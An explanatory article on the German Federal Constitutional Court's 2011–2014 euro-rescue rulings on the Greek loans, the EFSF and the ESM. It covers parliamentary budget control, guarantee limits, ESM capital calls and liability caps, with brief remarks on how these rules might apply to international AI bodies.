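# German Constitutional Court Limits on Open-Ended Financial Commitments: The Euro-Rescue Rulings and International AI Bodies

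## How Germany commits public money to international bodies

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court can strike down statutes that violate the Basic Law, the country's constitution. Between 2011 and 2014 it decided a series of cases about German money for indebted euro states: loans to Greece, a temporary rescue fund called the European Financial Stability Facility (EFSF), and its permanent successor, the European Stability Mechanism (ESM). All of them raised the question of whether a parliament may promise money abroad that later parliaments cannot refuse to pay. The Court held that it may, on conditions meant to keep the budget in the hands of the Bundestag, the elected lower house. None of the judgments concerns artificial intelligence, but an international AI agency, a shared computing project or a fund to spread the gains from AI would need the same kind of promises from its members.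 How far the Court's conditions would apply to those promises can only be inferred.

### From treaty to payment

A commitment usually starts when the government negotiates a treaty. If the treaty regulates the Federation's political relations or touches matters that belong to federal legislation, Article 59(2) of the Basic Law requires the legislature to approve it by statute, the Act of Assent, before Germany ratifies it. Article 23 sets stricter requirements for European Union matters. A statute that transfers sovereign powers to the EU needs the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, and one that changes the substance of the Basic Law needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers. *German Constitutional Foundations of and Limitations to EU Integration* explains that Article 23 takes these formal requirements from Article 79(2) and its substantive limits from Article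 79(3).

Under German law, an Act of Assent does not bind later parliaments. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Order of the Second Senate of 15 December 2015* (2015) state that treaties rank as ordinary federal statutes, unless a more specific article such as Article 23 applies, and that later legislatures must be able to revise what earlier ones enacted. A later Bundestag could therefore stop a payment domestically, but the treaty would still bind Germany internationally. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from using its own law to excuse non-performance, so Germany would be in breach until it withdrew or renegotiated.

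The federal government spends money under the annual Budget Act. Article 110 of the Basic Law requires the legislature to enact a balanced budget covering all federal revenue and spending. *Constitutional Change Through Euro Crisis Law* (Kröger and Mair, 2015) describes how ministries draft their own budgets, the finance ministry combines them and checks them against the tax forecast, and the cabinet sends the result to the Bundestag and the Bundesrat at the same time. The Bundesrat has six weeks to comment. After a first reading, the Bundestag's Budget Committee, which has around 40 members, reviews every item. The Bundestag then considers each ministry's budget separately in the second reading and the whole budget in the third.

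The yearly budget vote does not determine what Germany owes international bodies. Under section 3 of the Budgetary Principles Act, in the German Federal Ministry of Finance's English version (1969), the budget authorises the administration to spend but neither establishes nor cancels any claims or liabilities. If the Bundestag struck membership dues from the budget, Germany would still owe them. Payments can also continue without a budget. Germany entered 2025 without a Budget Act, and the Bundesministerium der Finanzen's circular *Vorläufige Haushaltsführung im Haushaltsjahr 2025* (2024) put federal authorities on the interim rules of Article 111, which allow the government to keep meeting the Federation's legal obligations.

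Parliament therefore has to exercise its control earlier, when the obligation arises. For most long-term spending, it does this through a commitment appropriation, a line in the current budget that lets the administration take on obligations falling due in later years. The Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) explains in *Einzelfragen zur Erforderlichkeit von Verpflichtungsermächtigungen im Bundeshaushalt* (2024) that once the administration has used such an appropriation, parliament is legally bound to provide the money in later budgets, so it must be involved beforehand. Budget law sets no express limit on the size or duration of these commitments, but the research service expects strong constitutional objections to an appropriation designed to permanently prevent changes of policy.

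Treaties that need an Act of Assent are exempt from this requirement. The exemption makes sense because the legislature has already approved the treaty by statute. But the Bundestag then doesn't vote on a separate sum for later years, so any control it wants over future costs has to be written into the treaty or the Act of Assent.

Article 115 requires a federal statute for any guarantee that may lead to spending in future years, as it does for borrowing, and the statute must fix the amount or make it determinable. A guarantee statute authorises the finance ministry to promise payment if a borrower or fund defaults. The ministry can do this without an Act of Assent. In the EFSF case, the statute's defenders argued that Article 59(2) did not apply because the fund's framework agreement was not an agreement under international law. The constitutional "debt brake" of 2009 caps borrowing, and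 at the time of the rulings it limited the federal deficit to 0.35% of GDP in normal conditions. Article 115 contains no such figure for guarantees, and in 2011 the Court left open whether the debt brake restricts them. The amendment of March 2025, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Artikel 109, 115 und 143h)* (2025), changed the borrowing limits but not the guarantee rule.

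Article 112 lets the finance minister approve spending outside the budget without the Bundestag, but only for an unforeseen and unavoidable need. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the Court in 1977 read "unforeseen" broadly, to cover any need that the minister, the government or the legislature had failed to foresee. It read "unavoidable" strictly. The spending must be absolutely necessary, and so urgent that no reasonable person would wait for a supplementary budget or the next regular one. This leaves little room to bypass parliament for a major international payment, because the minister would have to explain why the payment could not wait for legislation, and the EFSF guarantee statute took only eleven days from first draft to promulgation.

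### The articles behind the cases

None of these budget provisions caps what the Bundestag may promise abroad. The Court based its limits on three articles that do not mention money. Article 20 makes Germany a democracy in which all state authority comes from the people. Article 38 gives citizens the right to elect the Bundestag. Article 79(3) protects certain principles, including those of Article 20, from any constitutional amendment. Article 79(3) does not list Article 38, but its protection extends to the right to vote because the Court treats the democratic principles of Article 20 as part of that right.

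The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the judgment of the Second Senate of 7 September 2011* (2011) and the reasons that follow them connect these articles to the budget. Elections are supposed to let citizens govern themselves through their representatives, not just formally legitimize state power. Deciding on public revenue and spending is a core function of parliament. If the Bundestag gave up those decisions, citizens would be electing a body that lacked the means to act on their vote. A large enough surrender of budgetary power therefore violates each voter's right under Article 38, and no majority can make it lawful, because even a constitutional amendment may not alter the democratic core.

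The Court constructed this argument itself. It first derived limits on European integration from the right to vote in its 1993 judgment on the Maastricht Treaty, and it developed them in its 2009 Lisbon judgment. Kröger and Mair point out that the phrase "overall budgetary responsibility", the Court's term for the Bundestag's duty and power to decide revenue and spending itself, does not appear in the Basic Law. The Basic Law also does not mention a right of voters to challenge rescue statutes. German scholars had objected since the Maastricht judgment to a form of review that any citizen can initiate. In 2011 the Court cited their criticism but kept its position, with one of the eight judges voting against admitting the complaints.

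### Voters and state organs before the Court

Two kinds of proceedings can bring a financial commitment before the Court. The first is the constitutional complaint. Anyone can lodge one by claiming that an act of public authority has violated a fundamental right or one of several equivalent rights, including Article 38, according to the Court's *What is a constitutional complaint?* The legal basis is now Article 94 of the Basic Law. Older judgments cite Article 93 because a reform later moved the provision, according to the German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *It must not be possible for the rule of law* (2024).

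Article 38 of the Basic Law gives citizens no general right to have the lawfulness of majority decisions reviewed. Voters who bring a complaint about the budget must show in detail that the Bundestag's powers may be eroded, and they must challenge a German act. In 2011 the Federal Constitutional Court refused to hear complaints against the decisions that the euro governments had taken jointly in Brussels, and examined only the two German guarantee statutes.

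The other route is a dispute between state organs (*Organstreit*). The Federal Constitutional Court's *Organstreit proceedings* explains that the highest federal organs and their equivalents may apply when they disagree about their constitutional rights and duties, since none has authority over the others. Parliamentary groups use this route against the government. They only have to argue that someone has infringed parliament's rights, not that the commitment hollows out democracy. In 2009, for instance, the constitutional court of the German state of Saxony found that a guarantee had violated the state parliament's budget rights because the budget statute did not sufficiently authorise it.

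In the Federal Constitutional Court's file numbers, "BvR" marks a constitutional complaint and "BvE" a dispute between constitutional organs. The same treaty can lead to both kinds of case. The court's *Judgment of 30 June 2009* (2009) on the Treaty of Lisbon, for example, carries two BvE numbers and four BvR numbers.

### Forms of financial obligation

International bodies raise money from their members in several ways, which differ in who sets the amount and what triggers payment. The figures in the examples are invented.

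| Form | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed contribution | Compulsory dues: the organisation divides its budget among members by a scale | Budget of €200 million, German share 8%: Germany owes €16 million that year |
| Voluntary contribution | The member decides each time whether to give, and how much | Germany gives €5 million this year and may give nothing next year |
| Guarantee | The member pays only if a borrower or fund defaults | Germany guarantees 25% of a €1 billion loan: it pays nothing if the borrower repays, and up to €250 million if not |
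| Paid-in capital | The part of a member's share that it pays at the start | Of a €1 billion share, Germany pays €100 million on joining |
| Callable capital | The part the organisation may demand later, through a capital call | The other €900 million stays in Berlin until a call; a call for a tenth of it costs €90 million |

A voluntary contribution leaves Germany the most freedom, though a signed promise covering several years binds it like any other contract. Guarantees and callable capital can be far larger than anything a government would pay in cash, because they may never have to be paid. Their maximum is normally known from the start, but not whether or when Germany will have to pay. Assessed contributions are due every year, but their size depends on a budget that the organisation adopts later, perhaps against Germany's vote.

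### The euro crisis in outline

The euro states share a currency but keep separate budgets and debts. In late 2009 and early 2010 it became clear that Greece's 2009 deficit was almost 13% of GDP rather than the 5% reported earlier. Its debt was forecast to reach 125% of GDP in 2010, more than twice the EU's reference value of 60%. Investors demanded ever higher interest, and after a rating downgrade on 9 April 2010 the risk premium on Greek bonds rose to record levels. On 23 April Greece asked for help, mainly to meet its liabilities on the bond markets. The euro states and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) put together a three-year programme of €110 billion, of which the euro states were to lend up to €80 billion. Germany's share was about €22.4 billion. The state development bank KfW would lend the money, and a statute of 7 May 2010 authorised the finance ministry to guarantee the loans.

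Two days later, with the crisis threatening to spread, the euro governments agreed to create the EFSF, a company under Luxembourg law that would borrow on the markets and lend the proceeds, under strict conditions, to euro states in difficulty. Its member states backed its bonds with guarantees of €440 billion. The Bundestag authorised €123 billion of these, with a possible 20% on top, and in autumn 2011 raised the figure to €211 billion by 523 votes to 85. The governments had designed the EFSF as a three-year emergency measure, and the original German statute allowed new guarantees only until 30 June 2013. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, told the Court that it viewed a long-term facility critically because standing support would weaken each state's responsibility for its own finances. The euro states nevertheless replaced the EFSF with a permanent organisation, the ESM, whose members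 subscribe paid-in and callable capital. Opponents went to court to block German participation, but the judges allowed it, first in an interim ruling in September 2012 and finally in March 2014 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2014).

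## The 2011 ruling on Greek aid and the temporary rescue fund

The Federal Constitutional Court gave its first full judgment on the euro rescue on 7 September 2011, under the file number 2 BvR 987/10. Five complainants, including the economists Wilhelm Hankel and Joachim Starbatty, had filed together, and the politician Peter Gauweiler had filed separately. They challenged the statutes behind the Greek loans and the EFSF, as well as many European decisions and the European Central Bank's purchases of government bonds. The Court had refused in May and June 2010 to stop the measures by temporary injunction, so both statutes had been in force for more than a year when it ruled. It rejected every complaint, but in its reasons it set out for the first time the conditions on which the Bundestag may guarantee the debts of other states.

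### From the right to vote to the budget

The complainants faced a difficulty because the Bundestag had passed both statutes itself. Its lawyers told the Court that Article 38 does not protect voters from their own elected legislature. The federal government added that earlier cases had dealt with transfers of sovereign powers to the EU, and that Germany had transferred nothing here. On this view, the Bundestag had not lost its budget power by using it.

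The Federal Constitutional Court started from the premise that a vote loses its value if the elected parliament no longer controls the budget. It singled out the budget among parliament's powers because parliament uses it to supervise the government and to spread public burdens equally among citizens. Since revenue is limited, parliament also has to weigh every task against the others, which is why Germans treat the yearly budget debate as a general debate on policy.

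The Court next dealt with the objection that the Bundestag had acted freely. A guarantee signed this year may fall due after the next election, when a different majority has to pay. The Court therefore asked whether the present Bundestag *or a future one* would still be able to decide on the budget on its own responsibility. If not, the present majority has given away a power that also belongs to later voters. The Court denied that this limit restricts parliament's budget power, since its purpose is to preserve that power. It compared the limit to the debt brake of 2009, which also ties parliaments down so that they can still act in the long term. The comparison is imperfect, because two-thirds majorities wrote the debt brake into the Basic Law, while the judges derived the limit on guarantees themselves.

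On the government's point about sovereign powers, the Court held that a guarantee, though it transfers no power, can have an equivalent effect if the Bundestag can no longer control its own budget. It extended the protection of Article 38 "at all events" to comparable treaty commitments with an institutional connection to the EU. Peter Huber, one of the eight judges, later explained in *The Euro Crisis Jurisprudence of the Federal Constitutional Court* (2013) that governments cannot get around the limits on integration by switching to treaties under ordinary international law. The EFSF, which the euro states had set up outside the EU treaties, was such an arrangement.

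The last step allows individual voters to bring complaints to the Court, because the right belongs to each of them. They must show in detail that parliament's powers may be eroded, which sounds strict, but the judges applied this requirement generously here. No earlier decision had settled when a guarantee violates the right to vote, so they accepted as sufficient the argument that the two statutes were only the first steps towards an unprecedented automatic liability.

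The federal government, a state government or a quarter of the members of the Bundestag can ask the Court to review any federal statute. Such a request would have made this construction unnecessary, but none of them made one, as Recker points out in *Euro Rescue Package Case*. Recker thinks the Court had to stretch to find a basis for the case, and regards the voter's complaint as compensation for the influence that citizens lose when powers move abroad. The judges were unanimous on the merits.

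The strength of the derivation depends a good deal on how much one reads into the word "democracy". Huber traces the derivation to a specifically German idea of democracy, which rests on each person's right to political self-determination and ultimately on human dignity. He concedes that critics might call this an exaggeration, and notes that Switzerland, which he calls Europe's most democratic state, recognises no principle of democracy in this sense. Someone who sees democracy as a set of procedures for reaching decisions would find little wrong with a properly adopted statute, however much it promised.

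The Court considered only the budget argument on its merits. The complainants had also argued that the rescue threatened price stability and so violated their right to property under Article 14. The Court declined to examine this claim because they had not shown any substantial loss in the euro's purchasing power.

### The rules

The Federal Constitutional Court accepted that Germany may take on substantial financial commitments, as well as legal ones, when it joins systems of collective security or takes part in European integration. But the Bundestag must still make its own decisions on revenue and spending, rather than merely re-enact what others have decided. In the Court's phrase, it must remain "the master of its decisions". Guarantees that keep other euro states solvent threaten this in a way that ordinary guarantees do not, and the Court laid down a series of rules for them.

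The Bundestag may not hand its budgetary responsibility to others through vague authorisations. If a statute lets the finance ministry guarantee "what is necessary", the ministry rather than parliament decides how much to risk and for whom. Piecha (2011), in *Griechenland-Soforthilfe und Euro-Rettungsschirm*, describes this as a ban on blank authorisations, which secures the Bundestag's influence over the result.

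Even by statute, the Bundestag may not submit to a financial mechanism that can lead to burdens it cannot foresee, unless its consent is required before they arise. This rule covers lost revenue as well as spending, and it applies to a series of measures that look harmless individually but together create an incalculable burden. Parliament may still join a scheme whose eventual cost is unclear, so long as it gets another binding vote before the cost falls on Germany. The Federal Constitutional Court's press release on the judgment, *Constitutional complaints lodged against aid measures for Greece* (2011), states the rule as a positive duty on the Bundestag to ensure, when it sets up such a mechanism, that its approval will be needed again later.

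**No automatic liability that is unlimited and beyond control.** The Bundestag may not agree to a guarantee or payment scheme that has no strict conditions, has no limit on its effects, and escapes parliament's influence once it has started. The German judgment uses the term *Bürgschafts- oder Leistungsautomatismus* (automatic guarantees or payments), so the rule covers payments as well as guarantees (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2011). The Court worried that other states' fiscal decisions could otherwise cause irreversible and possibly massive restrictions on German policy. Because the ban is worded to cover schemes with all three features, it does not obviously apply to an automatic liability that is capped, or to an open-ended one that the Bundestag can stop.

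**Permanent treaty mechanisms may not amount to liability for other states' free decisions.** This ban applies "above all" where the consequences are hard to calculate, which suggests that it could also cover calculable liabilities. The Court drew support from the EU treaties, which forbid member states to assume each other's debts and presuppose that national budgets are independent. The underlying problem is accountability, because German voters can remove a German government that borrows too much but have no vote on another state's government whose borrowing they would have to cover.

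The Bundestag must specifically approve each large-scale aid measure that the federal government takes out of solidarity at international or EU level, if the measure involves public spending. A general vote in favour of helping the euro is not enough. Huber says the purpose is public debate and accountability, so the amount, duration and conditions of a loan or guarantee should all be decided where voters can follow the argument.

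**Continuing influence on how the money is used.** Some agreements, such as participation in a rescue fund, are so large that they may affect the structure of parliament's budget power. The Bundestag must consent to each use of money under these agreements and keep sufficient influence over how the money is handled afterwards. Without that influence, a fund could win approval for a loan on strict terms and relax the terms a year later.

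The last two rules are less clear than they look. Piecha reads the judgment as not requiring a vote on every decision if parliament has enough influence in other ways. For the largest agreements, that reading is hard to reconcile with the wording, which requires both consent to each disposal and continuing influence. But it fits the decision on the Greek statute, where the Court accepted much less than a vote on each guarantee.

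### Why both statutes survived

The complainants' most striking argument was about the size of the two authorisations, which together came to about €170 billion, well over half the federal budget. The Court reviews such sums only for a manifest breach of the ultimate limit, and found none. *The Euro crisis* (2011), an editorial in the *European Constitutional Law Review*, praised the judges for their restraint when they could have helped to destroy the currency. The rest of the outcome depended on how the statutes were drafted.

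The Greek statute was the easier of the two for the Federal Constitutional Court. It named one borrower and one purpose, and capped the guarantees at Germany's share of the loans. The state bank could lend no more than €8.4 billion of that share in the first year. The statute also rested on an agreed programme of savings and reforms, with the loans paid in instalments that depended on quarterly targets. The court concluded that the Bundestag had made most of the decisions itself, so the budget committee's role could be limited to receiving information when the ministry gave the guarantees.

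The EFSF statute could not name a borrower because nobody knew which state would need help next, so it set other limits. Neither the government nor the fund could raise the guarantee ceiling without parliament's approval, and the authorisation to give new guarantees was temporary. The euro states first had to agree that a member's solvency was in danger and that the EU's own smaller rescue mechanism would not suffice. The member then had to accept an economic programme, which the euro states also had to approve unanimously. Unanimity mattered to the Court because it gave the German government a decisive say over every rescue.

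Gauweiler had complained that members of the Bundestag voted on the EFSF without having seen its articles of association. He had also objected that a veto is of little use under the political pressure of a crisis, when a government that uses it may be blamed for a collapse. The judges relied on the legal right of veto and did not examine how freely a government could use it. They assessed the veto together with the limits on amount, time and purpose, in what they called an overall consideration, so the judgment does not show whether they would have upheld the statute if any one of these had been missing.

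Another part of the reasoning is weaker. The Court found that Germany was not sliding into a community of shared liability, partly because the treaty rules on the monetary union do not allow it. One of the complainants' main questions was whether the rescue itself had broken those rules. The Court did not answer it, since voters cannot use a constitutional complaint to enforce EU law. Piecha objects that the judges could not treat the stability of the monetary union as the basis of German consent without examining whether that basis still held. He would have liked them at least to discuss referring the question to the European Court of Justice. The Court did qualify its finding by saying that it saw no reason "at present" to assume an irreversible process.

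### From "endeavour" to prior consent

The court did not accept section 1(4) of the EFSF statute as written. The clause required the government to "endeavour to reach agreement" with the budget committee before giving a guarantee. The committee could state its opinion. If compelling reasons forced the government to act before there was agreement, it had to inform the committee without delay and justify the urgency in detail. Gauweiler argued that this left the decision with the government if the two disagreed, since it could try to persuade the committee, fail, and sign anyway.

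The Court agreed with him on this point. Even combined with the cap, the stated purpose and the deadline, a duty to try did not secure the Bundestag's continuing influence. The judges interpreted the clause in conformity with the constitution, a technique that saves a statute from being declared void by giving it a meaning the Basic Law allows. On their reading, the government must obtain the committee's consent *before* it gives a guarantee. The German verb in the statute, *bemüht sich*, means only "makes an effort", and Huber admits that the Court reached its reading "by pushing the boundaries of interpretation". In effect the judges rewrote the clause without interrupting a rescue that was already under way.

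According to the research service of the Deutscher Bundestag, the ruling left the exception for compelling reasons untouched, so the government could still sign first and explain later. Markets can move within hours in a debt crisis, so a government will often be able to claim urgency.

The EFSF needed prior consent, but the Greek loans did not. The Court explained this difference only by saying that the content of the Greek authorisation was largely defined. The likely reason is that each EFSF guarantee involved choices the Bundestag had not yet made, including which state to help and on what terms. If so, the Basic Law requires more later control when parliament settles less at the start. Parliament would have to be involved again under a framework for unknown future cases, while reports to the committee could be enough under a detailed statute for a single loan.

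The Court also said little about who must consent. As Piecha notes, its general rules refer to the Bundestag, but when it applied them it accepted the budget committee's consent. Soon afterwards, a bill before the Bundestag proposed participation rights that varied with the importance of each decision. The resulting statute allowed a panel of nine members to decide in urgent or confidential cases, and on 27 October 2011 the Court suspended that arrangement by interim order.

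### One guarantee drafted twice

To see how the rules apply to a legal text, suppose the euro states set up a new fund that may issue €80 billion of bonds and lend the proceeds to members in trouble. Germany would guarantee a quarter, or €20 billion. Of two drafts of the German statute and the fund's agreement, the first includes the features that the Court approved in 2011 and the second removes them.

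| Rule | Draft that should pass | Draft that should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Precise authorisation | The ministry may guarantee up to €20 billion, for loans to members that can no longer borrow on the markets | The ministry may give "the guarantees that financial stability requires" |
| No incalculable burden without prior consent | Germany owes a quarter of any loss and nothing beyond that | Germany also covers whatever the other guarantors cannot pay, without a new vote |
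| No unlimited automatic liability | The fund lends only under a strict programme, within the ceiling | Any member's missed bond payment triggers the guarantee, with no conditions and no ceiling |
| No permanent liability for other states' free decisions | New guarantees end after three years, and every member must approve each loan | The scheme has no end date and covers whatever debt its members choose to issue |
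| Specific approval | The budget committee must consent before each guarantee | One vote at the start covers all later guarantees |
| Continuing influence | Changes to a loan's terms need the committee's consent | The fund's directors may change the terms or use the money for something else |

Suppose a borrower defaults on an €8 billion loan. Germany pays €2 billion under the first draft, but under the second it could owe the whole €8 billion if the other guarantors are in difficulty. The other members could issue another €40 billion of debt the following year, and Germany's exposure would grow without any decision in Berlin.

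In both drafts Germany pays because another state has failed to repay, but under the first it agreed to that particular loan, on known conditions and up to a known sum. The second draft's defects overlap, because removing the ceiling makes the authorisation imprecise and the burden incalculable, and also removes the limit on automatic liability. Smaller changes to the first draft are harder to judge. If it required the government only to consult the budget committee before each guarantee, it would have the same flaw as section 1(4), and a court would have to reinterpret the clause or strike it down. If it merely lacked an end date, it might still pass, because the ban on permanent mechanisms concerns those that amount to liability for other states' free decisions.

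In 2011 the real test case for the failing draft was the eurobond, a bond that the euro states would issue together and for which each would be liable in full. Calliess (2011), in *Die Stabilität des Euro in der Falle*, placed eurobonds in a grey area. He thought much would depend on whether every participating state had to consent, whether the bonds were limited in volume and duration, and whether they came with clear conditions for repairing national budgets. Calliess reports that other lawyers had already drawn opposite conclusions from the same judgment, with Daniel Thym seeing an absolute limit on collective liability and Christoph Möllers considering eurobonds still permissible.

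It was debatable whether the rules bind anyone, since the complaints had failed and the rules appear only in the Court's reasons. The Court's settled view is that the reasons supporting a decision are binding along with the result, but part of the legal literature treats only the result as binding. Calliess thought the rules on permanent mechanisms and specific approval were probably supporting reasons, so on the Court's view future rescue plans would have to respect them.

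The next such plan was the permanent fund, the ESM. Calliess expected it to pass because, although the fund had no end date, each loan would come with conditions and limits on time and amount. Piecha thought a permanent transfer mechanism would not easily clear Article 79(3), but doubted that the judges would strike it down. A year later, in *2 BvR 1390/12* (2012), the Federal Constitutional Court decided that Germany could ratify the treaty only if its liability was capped in a way that bound the other members too.

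## The 2012 and 2014 rulings on the permanent rescue fund

Unlike the EFSF, the European Stability Mechanism has no end date, so the Court had to apply rules it had written for a temporary scheme to a permanent one. The fund's members subscribed its capital when they joined, and in Article 8(4) of its treaty they promised "irrevocably and unconditionally" to provide it. The Court went through the treaty clause by clause, looking for ways Germany might come to owe money that the Bundestag had not agreed to pay.

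The Court ruled on the treaty creating the permanent rescue fund in 2012 and again in 2014. The Bundestag and the Bundesrat approved the treaty on 29 June 2012, and opponents asked the Court to stop the Federal President from completing the ratification. More than 11,000 people had joined a single constitutional complaint, and the parliamentary group of the left-wing party Die Linke brought a dispute between state organs. On such urgent requests, the Court normally leaves the merits aside and compares the harm of waiting with the harm of going ahead. On 12 September, however, the Federal Constitutional Court (2012) summarily reviewed the merits, because Germany could not easily withdraw from the treaty after ratifying it. The judges accepted that a delay might do serious economic damage, but they refused to weigh that damage against democracy, which Article 79(3) protects.

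The same eight judges issued the final judgment on 18 March 2014. The Federal Constitutional Court (2014) confirmed the main findings of the summary review and set out in more detail how Germany must budget for the fund's demands.

### How the fund takes money from its members

The treaty set the ESM's authorised capital at €700 billion, divided into seven million shares. Germany took 1,900,248 shares, or 27.1464%, worth €190.0248 billion. Of the total capital, €80 billion is paid-in, including €21.71712 billion from Germany. The other €620 billion is callable, including €168.30768 billion from Germany. According to the ESM, each member's portion reflects its population and economic output.

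The ESM raises the money for its loans mainly by borrowing on the markets, and its capital gives investors security. Under the terms for capital calls that the ESM (2012) issued in October 2012, members had to keep paid-in capital at 15% or more of the fund's outstanding bonds while they were still paying their instalments, so each euro of paid-in capital supported at most €6.67 of debt. The ESM can demand capital from its members in three ways.

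| Capital call | Purpose | Who makes it | Time to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| General call, Article 9(1) | Any purpose, such as collecting the initial capital | Board of Governors (the finance ministers), unanimously | Up to four months |
| Replenishing call, Article 9(2) | Restoring paid-in capital after losses | Board of Directors (one director per member), by simple majority | Up to two months |
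| Emergency call, Article 9(3) | Preventing a default on the ESM's own debts | Managing Director, without a vote | Seven days |

The English version of the 2014 judgment gives four months for the replenishing call as well, but the ESM's own terms set two.

Suppose a borrower fails to repay €10 billion and the ESM's reserve fund is empty. The ESM covers the loss from its paid-in capital, which falls from €80 billion to €70 billion. The Board of Directors may then call €10 billion to refill it, and Germany owes €2.71 billion of that. If the ESM also lacked the cash to repay bonds falling due, the Managing Director would have to call the missing amount, and Germany would have a week to pay its part.

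Only the general call depends on Germany's agreement, and the German statute on financing the ESM requires the budget committee to approve it first. The replenishing and emergency calls oblige Germany to pay without any further decision by the Bundestag. One complainant objected that parliament could not prevent the losses that lead to such calls. The Federal Constitutional Court answered that the Bundestag votes on every rescue, including its amount, terms and duration, and so itself creates the main basis for any later call.

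This answer works for bad loans but less well for losses from the ESM's own borrowing and investing. The complainant pointed out that the fund would probably lend for long periods and refinance itself with shorter loans, so a rise in interest rates could cause losses that no parliament had approved. The judges admitted that the Bundestag has no comparable influence over such losses. They relied on the ESM's guidelines for borrowing and investment, which the budget committee must approve before Germany can vote for them, and on the government's expectation that such losses would not occur. Guidelines can reduce the risk but cannot exclude it, so Germany's main protection is the cap on its total liability.

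The 2011 judgment had left unclear whether the ban on automatic liability covers schemes with a fixed maximum. When the Court accepted a call payable within seven days, it in effect decided that the ban does not cover such schemes, at least where parliament has approved both the maximum and the loans that create most of the risk. But the maximum then has to be certain, and in 2012 the judges were not sure that it was.

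### The cap and the increased capital call

Article 8(5) limits each member's liability "in all circumstances" to its portion of the authorised capital. For Germany this appeared to mean a ceiling of €190.0248 billion, but Article 25(2) cast doubt on that. If a member fails to pay its part of a replenishing or emergency call, the ESM makes a "revised increased" call on all members so that it still receives the full amount, and it raises the remaining members' contribution rates proportionally.

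For example, suppose the ESM makes an emergency call for €50 billion and members holding 40% of the capital fail to pay. Germany owes €13.6 billion of the original call. The other members, who hold 60% of the capital, must then raise the whole sum, so Germany's share rises to 27.1464 ÷ 60, or 45.2%, which is €22.6 billion. The Court accepted this much. Germany would pay earlier than planned, and temporarily in place of others, but still within its own callable capital.

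The difficulty arises with larger sums. If the ESM called all €620 billion of callable capital and the same members failed to pay, Germany's share of the revised call would be €280.5 billion, but its callable capital is only €168.3 billion. Either Germany pays no more than that and the ESM receives less than it called, or Article 25(2) overrides the ceiling.

The Federal Constitutional Court thought that the liability ceiling in Article 8(5) probably applied to claims by the ESM itself as well as to claims by its creditors. The next sentence of the treaty already excludes any liability of members for the ESM's obligations, so a ceiling that protected them only against creditors would serve no purpose. The wording of Article 9 supported the same reading, because it allows the ESM to call "authorised unpaid capital", and a member that has paid for all its shares has none left.

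The oral hearing had also brought out arguments on the other side. Article 25(2) contains no ceiling of its own. A member that pays extra gets the money back once the late payer settles, so one could call the payment an advance that does not count towards the ceiling. Another argument was that the increased call exists for emergencies. If members could refuse to pay more until the ESM had completed a capital increase, the fund might run out of money just when investors were doubting it.

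The judges did not think this was the better reading, but they could not rule it out. That was a problem because, they held, the constitution requires the burden on the budget to be clear and definite. They could not solve it by reinterpreting the clause themselves, as they had done with the EFSF statute in 2011, because their interpretation would not have bound the other ESM members. Under Article 37, the Board of Governors decides disputes about the treaty without the vote of the member concerned, which can then take the matter only to the Court of Justice of the European Union. If Germany had ratified the treaty relying on its own reading and lost such a dispute, it would have owed the money.

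The Court therefore refused to stop the ratification but set conditions. Germany could ratify only if it ensured under international law that no provision of the treaty could create payment obligations above its subscribed capital without the German representative's agreement, and that parliament would be kept informed. Germany also had to make clear that it would not be bound by the treaty at all if these reservations proved ineffective.

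The German finance ministry drafted a joint interpretative declaration, and the members agreed on it in Brussels on 26 September 2012. They issued it the next day, when the treaty entered into force, and Germany repeated it in its own declaration. Under this text, Article 8(5) limits *all* payment liabilities under the treaty. No provision may lead to payments above a member's portion of the capital without the prior agreement of that member's representative and "due regard to national procedures". In the example with the €280.5 billion, Germany would now pay €168.3 billion, and the ESM would have to find the other €112.2 billion elsewhere or ask its members for a capital increase.

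In 2014, one complainant still doubted whether a unilateral German declaration had any effect in international law. The Federal Constitutional Court did not need to decide this, because every member had made a declaration in the same words. The practical reason to insist on a joint text is that one state's view of a treaty need not bind the others, whereas an agreement among all the parties on a clause's meaning carries far more weight. The ceiling also protects every member, although only Germany's court had demanded it before ratification.

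The ESM accepted the result. Less than two weeks after the declarations, it issued terms for capital calls, whose notes on increased calls repeat that each member is liable only up to its portion of the capital. The ESM's press release *Klaus Regling welcomes German Constitutional Court's ruling* (2014) describes Germany's liabilities as limited to €190 billion. Regling was then the Managing Director, the official who would have to make an emergency capital call.

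The declarations were softer than the Court's demand in one respect. They call the agreed reading "an essential basis for the consent" of the contracting states, but do not say that Germany will leave the treaty if that reading is not upheld. In 2014 the judges nevertheless held that the declarations had effectively excluded the dangerous interpretation. They also accepted the size of the ceiling, which they considered a matter for the legislature unless its assessment was evidently wrong.

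The German representative can agree to exceed the ceiling, so the ceiling protects the Bundestag only if German law controls how that representative votes and the vote can block a decision.

### Why 27 percent is a veto

In the ESM's boards, each member has as many votes as it has shares. A member can block a decision if the others together hold less than the required percentage of the votes. Germany held 27.1464%, which left the others with 72.8536%.

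| Voting rule | Examples | Votes needed | Can Germany block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual agreement | New loans and their terms, new instruments, capital increases | All members taking part in the vote | Yes |
| Emergency procedure | Urgent loans, if the European Commission and the European Central Bank see a threat to the euro area | 85% of votes cast | Yes: the others have 72.85% |
| Qualified majority | Most other decisions | 80% of votes cast | Yes: the others have 72.85% |
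| Simple majority | Replenishing calls, dividends | More than 50% of votes cast | No |

A member needs more than 20% of the votes to block a decision that requires 80%, and more than 15% to block one that requires 85%. Both percentages refer to votes *cast*, and mutual agreement requires unanimity only among the members taking part. A German representative who stayed away would give up the veto, so the German statute requires the representative to take part. In matters that touch overall budgetary responsibility, the representative must vote against a proposal unless the full Bundestag has made a prior decision allowing a vote in favour or an abstention, which the statute treats alike.

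The Federal Constitutional Court relied on both parts of this arrangement. Parliament can instruct only the German representative, so its instructions would not help if the other members could outvote that representative. If German law left the representative free, the finance minister alone would hold the veto. In 2011 the Court had treated unanimity as only one of several safeguards, but it now described Germany's veto position as "required under constitutional law" for decisions that can affect overall budgetary responsibility. It accepted the simple-majority decisions, which fall outside the veto.

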